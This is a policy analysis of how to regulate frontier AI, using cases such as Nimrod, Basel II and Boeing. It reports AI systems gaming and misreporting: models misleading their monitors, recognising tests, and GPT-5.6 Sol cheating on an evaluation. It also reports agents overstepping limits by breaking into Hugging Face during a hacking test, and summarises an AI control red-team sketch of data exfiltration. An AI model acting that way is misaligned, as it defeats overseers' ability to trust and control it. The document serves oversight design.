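Ordinary workplace injuries are frequent enough to track statistically, but the National Academies warn that preventing them may do little to prevent explosions, fires and capsizings. Oil and gas leaks are a better proxy because a leak can lead to an explosion. Even so, a fall in leaks would not show how much safety cases had contributed to it. Britain also kept many specific rules for well-understood offshore dangers, and used safety cases for the risks those rules missed.

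### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005 with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. The aircraft had an air duct, which got very hot, close to places where fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the accident.

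He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for documents to support that conclusion. The record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the air-to-air refuelling equipment, which probably contributed to the fire, was added later. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing the record of last year's model when the new one has access to more tools.

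In the Nimrod case, neither the independent adviser nor the customer, which had to accept the work, examined it properly. A management-based rule that includes a reviewer should therefore make that reviewer responsible for checking the evidence as well as confirming that the document exists.

### Banks and their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers were to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Regulators had to approve the models first.

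Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 European Central Bank working paper. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which allowed a comparison with loans still under the older, standard approach. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the new system also defaulted more often than loans under the old one, even though the banks had rated them less risky.

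An honest modelling mistake could explain some of this, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their regulatory estimates implied. In 2017, international regulators agreed that a bank's models could not reduce the total risk figure used to set its capital below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

AI evaluations can create the same incentive to find less risk. As with the interest rates, an AI regulator could compare what a company tells it with how the company behaves commercially. For example, a developer might report that its model is poor at finding software flaws while selling it to security companies for that purpose.

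### Plans that miners did not trust

Gunningham and Sinclair examined Australian coal mines in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009). They found that a company's safety system could work well at one mine and poorly at another. Where workers distrusted management, people tended to follow the system only superficially, and head office could not fix that by improving the written system. The research relied on interviews, which can show how a plan fails but do not measure how much harm distrust causes.

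The finding matters for AI because engineers and testers are the first to notice many hazards. If they expect managers to ignore or punish bad news, a risk assessment can look complete while leaving out what they know. The employees who told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the risks may be few, but such distrust would undermine a management-based rule.

### When planning works

Planning seems to work best when a company benefits from good results. A factory can save money by cutting waste, but a bank could save money by underestimating risk. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's research on paper mills in four countries, which found that mills with committed managers had better environmental results. This is difficult for drafters to act on, because a law that requires managers to write a plan can't make them care about it.

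The company also needs to know how to control the hazard. Juice makers can heat their product, but oyster producers had no equivalent treatment. However, Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hidden hazards a company is best placed to find are often the ones it can most easily keep from an inspector.

Frequent small failures help because a company can learn from them that its plan is wrong before something worse happens. They also let outsiders check the company's risk estimates. Behn and colleagues could tell that banks had underestimated defaults because enough borrowers default each year to test the predictions. If a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk were equally biased, outsiders would have no similar record to test it against.

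These conditions vary a good deal among the hazards of frontier AI:

| Hazard | Does the developer benefit from preventing it? | Does it know how? | Does it get feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors that customers notice | Yes, since customers can leave | Often | Constantly |
| Help with cyberattacks | Partly, since most victims are outsiders | Partly | Often, though the developer may not learn of successful attacks |
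| Help with biological weapons | Partly, since a disaster would hurt the company too | Partly | It can see some suspicious requests but hopes never to see a success |
| Loss of control | Partly, for the same reason | Not reliably | From tests and near misses, though some models recognise tests |

So the familiar cycle suits the first two rows best. For the last two, a developer could be excellent at fixing everyday errors yet learn very little about the worst outcome, much as an oil company can reduce falls and cuts without making an explosion less likely. Near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are the best substitute for learning from the worst outcome itself. A management-based rule should require developers to treat an event like that as a failure of the plan, even if nobody was hurt.

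### Safety cases for frontier AI

The best argument for AI safety cases is that they require a developer to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. Under a safety framework, a developer might report that a model passed 12 evaluations. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why those results show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a reviewer could challenge each step of the argument. The developer can use new kinds of evidence when the technology changes, without waiting for a new law. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), also argue that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of the safety commitments they have already made.

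Korbak, Clymer and colleagues show what one might look like in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025). Their hypothetical developer wants to use an AI agent internally and has to argue that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, which plays the attacker, deliberately builds models that try to do so in a realistic copy of the company's systems. The argument then rests on these claims:

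- The red team got close to the best performance the agent could achieve at stealing data.
- The safeguards will work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The developer's estimate of the risk in real use is cautious enough to allow for the differences.

This approach has an advantage over ordinary testing because it evaluates whether the safeguards would hold if the agent were trying to defeat them, rather than assuming that the agent is well-behaved. A regulator can also see where the argument is weak. For instance, if the red team had only a week, the first claim deserves little confidence.

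The main objection is that nobody can justify enough confidence in such claims when the harm is catastrophic. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), tried to quantify confidence in an argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult, although the attempt helped to improve the argument. Even a small chance that an argument is wrong can greatly increase the overall risk. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly wrong and the risk is really one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times the stated figure.

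Evidence from 2026 strengthens the objection. Mills's sources said the strongest unreleased models sometimes mislead their monitors, and the second claim in the sketch is hard to defend for a model that does this. A developer might honestly conclude that it can't make the case.

Supporters could answer that a safety case is meant to stop a developer from using a model it can't show is safe enough. That answer holds only if the law forbids the developer from using the model in that situation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases that justified high confidence if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. A company racing its competitors would be under pressure to accept a weaker argument, and the Nimrod safety case shows how easily people do that even without a race.

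Requiring safety cases therefore seems worthwhile because they can expose weak reasoning, but a regulator shouldn't treat an accepted one as proof that a catastrophe is unlikely. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. An AI law could go further and require a separate team, with the same access to the model and the test results, to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous. The regulator would receive both that argument and the safety case.

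## Checking what companies do

A regulator that receives a safety case, or an argument against one, has to judge whether it is any good. Judging this is about the hardest job an inspector can have, and most rules demand less of inspectors.

### What an inspector has to verify

Suppose lawmakers want to stop AI agents in a hacking evaluation from attacking real companies, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Each form of rule would need a different inspection:

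| Rule | What the inspector checks | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: run hacking evaluations only on machines with no internet connection | The cables and network settings, on an unannounced visit | A competent network engineer |
| Performance standard: expert attackers with 200 hours cannot get a program out of the test network | Whether the attackers were skilled, had the full 200 hours and attacked the network the company really uses | A security specialist who can repeat part of the test |
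| Management-based: find the ways an evaluation could harm outsiders, and control them | Whether the plan covers the serious dangers, whether its controls would work and whether staff use them | Someone who could have written the plan |
| General duty: take reasonable care that evaluations harm nobody | What the company knew and did, usually after an incident | Investigators and a court |

A management-based rule requires two checks. To see whether a company follows its plan, an inspector can compare the plan with the logs and talk to staff. This is much like checking a prescriptive rule that the company wrote for itself.

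Judging the plan is harder, because its worst flaw may be a danger it leaves out. A plan could describe network isolation in detail but omit the possibility that an agent might persuade an employee to run its code elsewhere. An inspector needs to know roughly as much as the person who wrote the plan to notice the gap, and many people with that knowledge of frontier AI work for the developers. An inspector who knows less will tend to check only that the paperwork is complete.

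Test results also take some skill to check, because the checker must confirm that the company tested the same model it sells. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost weekly.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A government short of inspectors can have private auditors do the checking. The best evidence on how to get them to report honestly comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

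The system had formal safeguards. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

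Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

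- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

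Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had a strong preference for readings just below the limit:

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from the auditors' incentives and not from better firms joining the experiment.

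About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

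The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

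The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Two years may be too short to tell whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who recheck them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

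Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The delegated work included plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which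 killed 346 people.

According to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, the FAA office overseeing this work had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit acting for the FAA had 1,500. The agency also relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it.

A 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure shows how this happened. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. In 2016, another employee in that role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the FAA. Both problems were central to the two crashes.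 In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt "undue pressure".

Some of these failures broke no FAA rules, so punishing violations would not have been enough. Hiring more government engineers would not have been enough either, because the committee's staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found in an audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. The audit made 14 recommendations. Two are still listed as open on the OIG's website, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

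According to the same audit, the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, so delegation can work. In this case, delegation failed on a new feature that the company had a commercial reason to call old. Frontier AI developers add new abilities with every model, so an AI regulator should decide for itself which changes need a closer look.

### Who could check AI developers

The simplest option is for each developer to hire its own auditor. This needs no new agency, the auditor can start quickly, and a developer will share secrets more readily with a firm it chose. Six companies promised the White House they would do this by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). But as in Gujarat, a lenient auditor could expect more work, and an auditor with only five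 possible clients has even more reason to keep each one happy. It might also guard its reputation more carefully, but Duflo and colleagues point out that American experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough, even in markets with very few auditors.

A government could license auditors to keep out incompetent ones, but licensing alone doesn't make them independent. Gujarat had already certified the auditors who were inventing readings. The important reform is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. For example, the regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

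Two other parts of the Gujarat system would need changes. An auditor could spend months learning how a developer works, and randomly reassigning auditors every year would waste much of that effort, so assignments of two or three years would make more sense. Rechecks are also harder to interpret. When two engineers get very different readings from the same chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, but when only one of two teams gets a model to do something dangerous, the other may just have been less skilled. The first team should therefore have to keep its full transcripts and an exact copy of the model it tested.

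Rechecks can still be a strong deterrent. If an auditor skews ten results and the regulator rechecks a random 20% of all results, the regulator has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the skewed ones (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Governments could also place their own evaluators inside the companies, much as American meat inspectors work inside plants. These evaluators could see models that the company never releases, and they wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract. But they might come to share the company's views, or their superiors might overrule them, as happened at the FAA. A government also has a conflict of interest if it wants its country's companies to win a technological race.

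### Private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes going further by creating a market in regulation. The government would set outcomes, for example that a model must not make developing a biological weapon easier for terrorists than existing tools do. It would then license several competing private regulators. Each developer would choose a regulator and pay it to turn the outcomes into technical requirements and test the developer's models. A private regulator would have to keep showing the government that its methods achieve the outcomes, or it could lose its licence.

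The case for this is that elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, but they lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements and keep them current. Private regulators could pay for that expertise and would have a reason to invent better tests. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, who has a stake in how governments regulate AI because he co-founded Anthropic.

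The weak point is that the government has to measure outcomes to know whether a private regulator is doing its job. This could work for self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough to count. For biological weapons, this approach has the same problem as an ordinary performance standard. A lenient regulator and an excellent one would both have a record of zero attacks, and developers would have a reason to choose the lenient one.

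Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If that body certified that the developer met a high standard of care, people could not sue the developer for harm caused by customers misusing its models. Several bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards against them lowering their standards to attract developers. They would oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, so the arrangement would not become outdated whenever a model changed. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

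This would be much easier to pass than a mandatory scheme, but a developer with weak safeguards could stay out. Protection from lawsuits over customer misuse also gives developers little reason to guard against some dangers, such as a model escaping their control before it has any customers. If certification turned out to be lax, victims would have lost one of the few other ways to hold the company to account.

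For the worst hazards, the most promising arrangement seems to be for the regulator to assign and pay licensed auditors, and for a small government team to recheck their work. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it doesn't require the government to measure catastrophes that haven't happened.

### Whether governments have the staff

Even a small team needs experienced people. In an invented example, a full audit takes ten specialists six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. Auditing 20 models a year would then take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 people working 45 weeks each. Rechecking a fifth of that work would take five or six people. Those are small teams for a government, but they don't include anyone to inspect security, investigate incidents or read plans.

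The United States may not have even that much capacity. Its main body for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, calls the center "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The center's staff report to the White House, and this arrangement has raised concerns about their independence. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), published in July, reported that the director had resigned after three months.

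The center also lacks a firm legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law and authorise its funding. The center can borrow some expertise from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which apparently uses a newer acronym for the center, reports that the AI company Scale has produced a test of chemistry risks to help government agencies. But someone in government still has to be able to judge whether such a test is good.

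Before giving new duties to the center, or to its nearest counterparts, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, a drafter should get each body's current budget and staff numbers. Total headcount can mislead because it may include many policy and administrative staff. It is more useful to know how many staff can evaluate a model or challenge a safety case, and how many people with those skills developers have hired away in the past year.

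### Access to models, records and staff

An inspector who can use a model only as a customer does will miss a lot. Hadfield points out that outside testers can send a chatbot prompts about self-harm, but they can't see how often real users send such prompts or which filters are shaping the answers. They may not even know which model answered, or whether the developer changed it afterwards. A drafter should therefore give inspectors access to:

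- the exact version of the model that the company uses or sells, and a version without its usual refusals;
- models that only the company's own staff use;
- complete test results, including abandoned and failed tests;
- usage records, with customers' identities removed where possible;
- the people who ran the tests, without their managers in the room.

This access creates a security risk, since a copy of the weights on a government computer is one more copy for spies to steal. Inspectors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines, but then they have to check that those machines are running the right model.

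Regulators can't learn everything from records, so they also need employees who will talk to them. The Boeing survey reached Congress through a whistleblower. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, warned his general manager in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. He got a meeting five weeks later and suggested pausing production, as the military would. By Pierson's account, the manager answered that the military "is not a profit-making organization". His warning was about the factory, not MCAS, but his experience shows how little an internal complaint may achieve when stopping work is expensive.

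The people who told Mills about dangerous models at Anthropic and OpenAI went to a reporter. An AI law should give whistleblowers a confidential route to the regulator, protect contractors as well as employees, and override any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. It should also protect warnings about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a rule, since some of the worst failures to disclose dangers at Boeing were legal.

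### Penalties and the power to stop a release

Fines for frontier developers may need to be very large, because the expected fine has to exceed what a company gains from a violation. If a new model earns $20 million a day, a developer that skips a required 30-day test gains $600 million. A regulator that catches half of such violations would have to fine the developer more than $1.2 billion, whereas a $1 million fine would equal only 72 minutes of the model's revenue. For companies this large, drafters should tie the maximum fine to revenue or to the gain from the violation.

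The regulator also needs smaller penalties, because officials may hesitate to impose an enormous one for a late report. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could send a letter, issue a citation, threaten closure or have the electricity cut off. Companies and the managers responsible should face a separate penalty for misleading an auditor or inspector, because every other check depends on honest information.

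Fines come too late for a catastrophe, so the regulator must also be able to stop a release. To make this quick, Hadfield suggests requiring developers to register their most advanced models and penalizing business customers who use an unregistered one. If a serious danger appeared, the government could suspend the registration and customers would have to stop using the model. This would work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it would do much less about weights that people have already downloaded and nothing about a model that only the developer uses. The law therefore also needs to give the regulator direct power to halt internal use and further training.

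The 737 MAX shows that a regulator with the legal power to act can still be slow to use it. The FAA could ground the plane at any time, but according to Gates, it only began asking Boeing detailed questions about the MCAS software in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. The FAA's own report on MCAS was still in management review when the second plane crashed in March. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

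An AI regulator could avoid some of that delay if the law let it order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, on reasonable suspicion of a grave danger. To extend the pause, it would have to present its evidence to a court. The developer would lose some revenue if the suspicion was wrong, but the regulator could investigate while the model was paused.

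## How rules go out of date and how to revise them

A rule can stop working when the technology changes, even if the regulator enforces it firmly. For frontier AI, one of the first parts to go out of date is the definition of which models the law covers. Lawmakers have mostly based this definition on training compute.

### Calculating training compute

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers:

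training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per weight per token. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those are counted.

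Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than 40% of California's 10²⁶.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. Toner and Fist add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since they can't afford such large training runs. But 10²⁶ has no special scientific significance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) states that no research shows models above it are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure, and most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to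 cover the next generation of models.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If training efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a capability that takes *T* operations to train today will take *T*/*g*ᵗ in *t* years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Its author admits that the guess could change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, all between about 3 and 4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of 16 to 60, but covers only how quickly developers reduce the resources needed for a capability that someone has already reached.

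For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the formula gives:

| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 10 | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 50 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The rates in the lower rows are hard to believe over long periods. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold improvement between two fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain part of the gain. Some improvements also save more compute in large models than in small ones, so a rate measured at one scale may not hold at another. But even if *g* is only 2, a model with today's most worrying abilities could fall below California's threshold within a year or so.

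A fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of models behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be only 1/25 of the compute used there two years later. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025.

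David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models use about 100 times more compute than this, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers. In an earlier post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold gap opens in just under three years, so he is right that the bill would cover more companies over time, though not necessarily most of Silicon Valley.

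An agency that wants to update a threshold therefore has to know what the threshold is for. It would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep covering only the frontier, but lower it *g*-fold a year to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ and *g* is 10, the first approach gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years and the second gives 10²⁴, a 2,500-fold difference. A statute that only requires the agency to keep the threshold "up to date" leaves the agency to choose between these approaches.

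One solution is to use a rising compute threshold for duties that make sense only at the frontier, such as writing a safety case, and a separate trigger for known dangers. For example, any model that scored above a set level on a test of hacking skills would need certain safeguards, however little compute went into it. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops also discussed using development cost or the number of users as extra criteria.

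### Capability that training compute misses

Distillation can copy much of a model's ability with relatively little compute by training a smaller model on its outputs. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the copy would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Both BERT models are tiny by current standards, so the ratio may be quite different for frontier models.

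Models can also become more capable by using more compute after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. More reasoning time reliably improves its results on many tasks, with no further training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Other leading developers soon copied the approach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

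Training compute itself has become harder to define. Pre-training used to account for about 99% of it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that post-training had reached 10% to 20% by 2025. A drafter now has to decide whether to count:

- the compute used to generate artificial training data;
- training runs that failed and had to restart;
- learning that continues after release;
- the compute behind an older model that designed the new one.

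Each of these questions has several reasonable answers. If states choose different ones, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

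### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing a law's coverage on the company, so that it might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. They also point out that regulators already supervise whole companies in banking and insurance, where products also change quickly.

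A law that covers a company can deal with risks that don't belong to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of protecting secret training methods and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems. The law would still cover the company if it adopted a new training technique or shifted from training compute to reasoning at run time.

A test based on a company's spending would exempt a small firm that distilled a dangerous model, and might exempt a subsidiary unless the law counted spending across the whole corporate group. A fixed spending threshold would also go out of date. *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a threshold that covers only the leading companies today would cover many others in a few years. But costs are growing more slowly than compute, and companies already have to account for their spending, so a spending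 threshold should be easier to administer than a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see some role for requirements on individual models within a company-based law. For frontier AI, the company test seems the better main trigger because so much of the risk comes from companies' internal use of models and their research practices. The law would still need a capability trigger to cover small firms with distilled models.

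### Rule lag in numbers

Rule lag is the time from the date of the facts a rule is based on to the day the rule, or its revision, takes effect. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the latest figure at 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), based on a METR data file read in October 2026.

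| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January estimate for models since 2024) | 71-fold | 87,000-fold |
| **129 days (latest estimate for models since 2023)** | **19-fold** | **2,600-fold** |
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 7-fold | 175-fold |

The confidence interval on the latest estimate is 11-fold to 39-fold over 18 months, and roughly 600-fold to 17,000-fold over four years.

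Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If officials based a rule on that model, the rule took effect 18 months later, and the latest trend continued, models would by then be able to do tasks that take a person nearly six weeks. After four years, the figure would be about 15 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since the trend could easily change, and tasks that are 19 times longer are not necessarily 19 times as dangerous. But it does show that a rule based on what current models can't do soon goes out of date.

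The European Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose models in June 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on METR's revised scale. Those duties began to apply 26 months later, in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, with a time horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long as GPT-4's.

The measurements have fallen behind too, and a law that named METR's time-horizon test in 2025 would already need a different test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It was last updated in May 2026 and has no figures for several newer models. Metavert reports that METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

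Eighteen months would be quick for a government. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, with individual standards taking from 15 months to 19 years. NHTSA took more than three years to finalise its proposed rule on adaptive headlights, and NIST took almost four to revise its password guidelines, which bind far fewer organisations. These agencies had different procedures and priorities, so we can't use the figures to predict how long an AI agency would take. But a drafter who assumes annual revisions needs to explain how the agency will manage them.

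### Ways to revise a rule

The quickest way to change a numerical threshold is to let an agency do it without new legislation. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold this way, subject to objections from Parliament or the member governments. A statute that delegates this power should state what the threshold is meant to capture and set a deadline for each update, because without one the agency may never act.

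A formula could update the threshold automatically, for instance by setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the third-largest training run that developers reported to the regulator in the past year. Using the third-largest run would stop one company's enormous run from exempting everyone else. Such a formula works only for a threshold meant to follow the frontier. Also, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, training compute will become a worse proxy if progress comes increasingly from other sources.

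Scheduled reviews are slower but can cover the whole rule. They only produce advice, so lawmakers still have to change the law. The AI Act requires a regular review of its list of prohibited practices. In 2026, lawmakers cited that duty when they added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which had spread since the original Act. The review clause probably wasn't decisive, because the EU was already amending the Act for other reasons and the abuse had caused public anger.

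An expiry date puts pressure on lawmakers to act, but the rule lapses if they don't. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension. Companies that dislike a rule can also try to delay its renewal until it expires. It is therefore safer to put the expiry date on a technical detail than on the underlying duty. For example, a requirement to use a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could expire after two years, while the duty to monitor dangerous behaviour continued.

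#### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can avoid some revisions by approving expected changes in advance, as the FDA can for medical AI. The FDA normally has to review significant changes to a medical device, so retraining a model on new data would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

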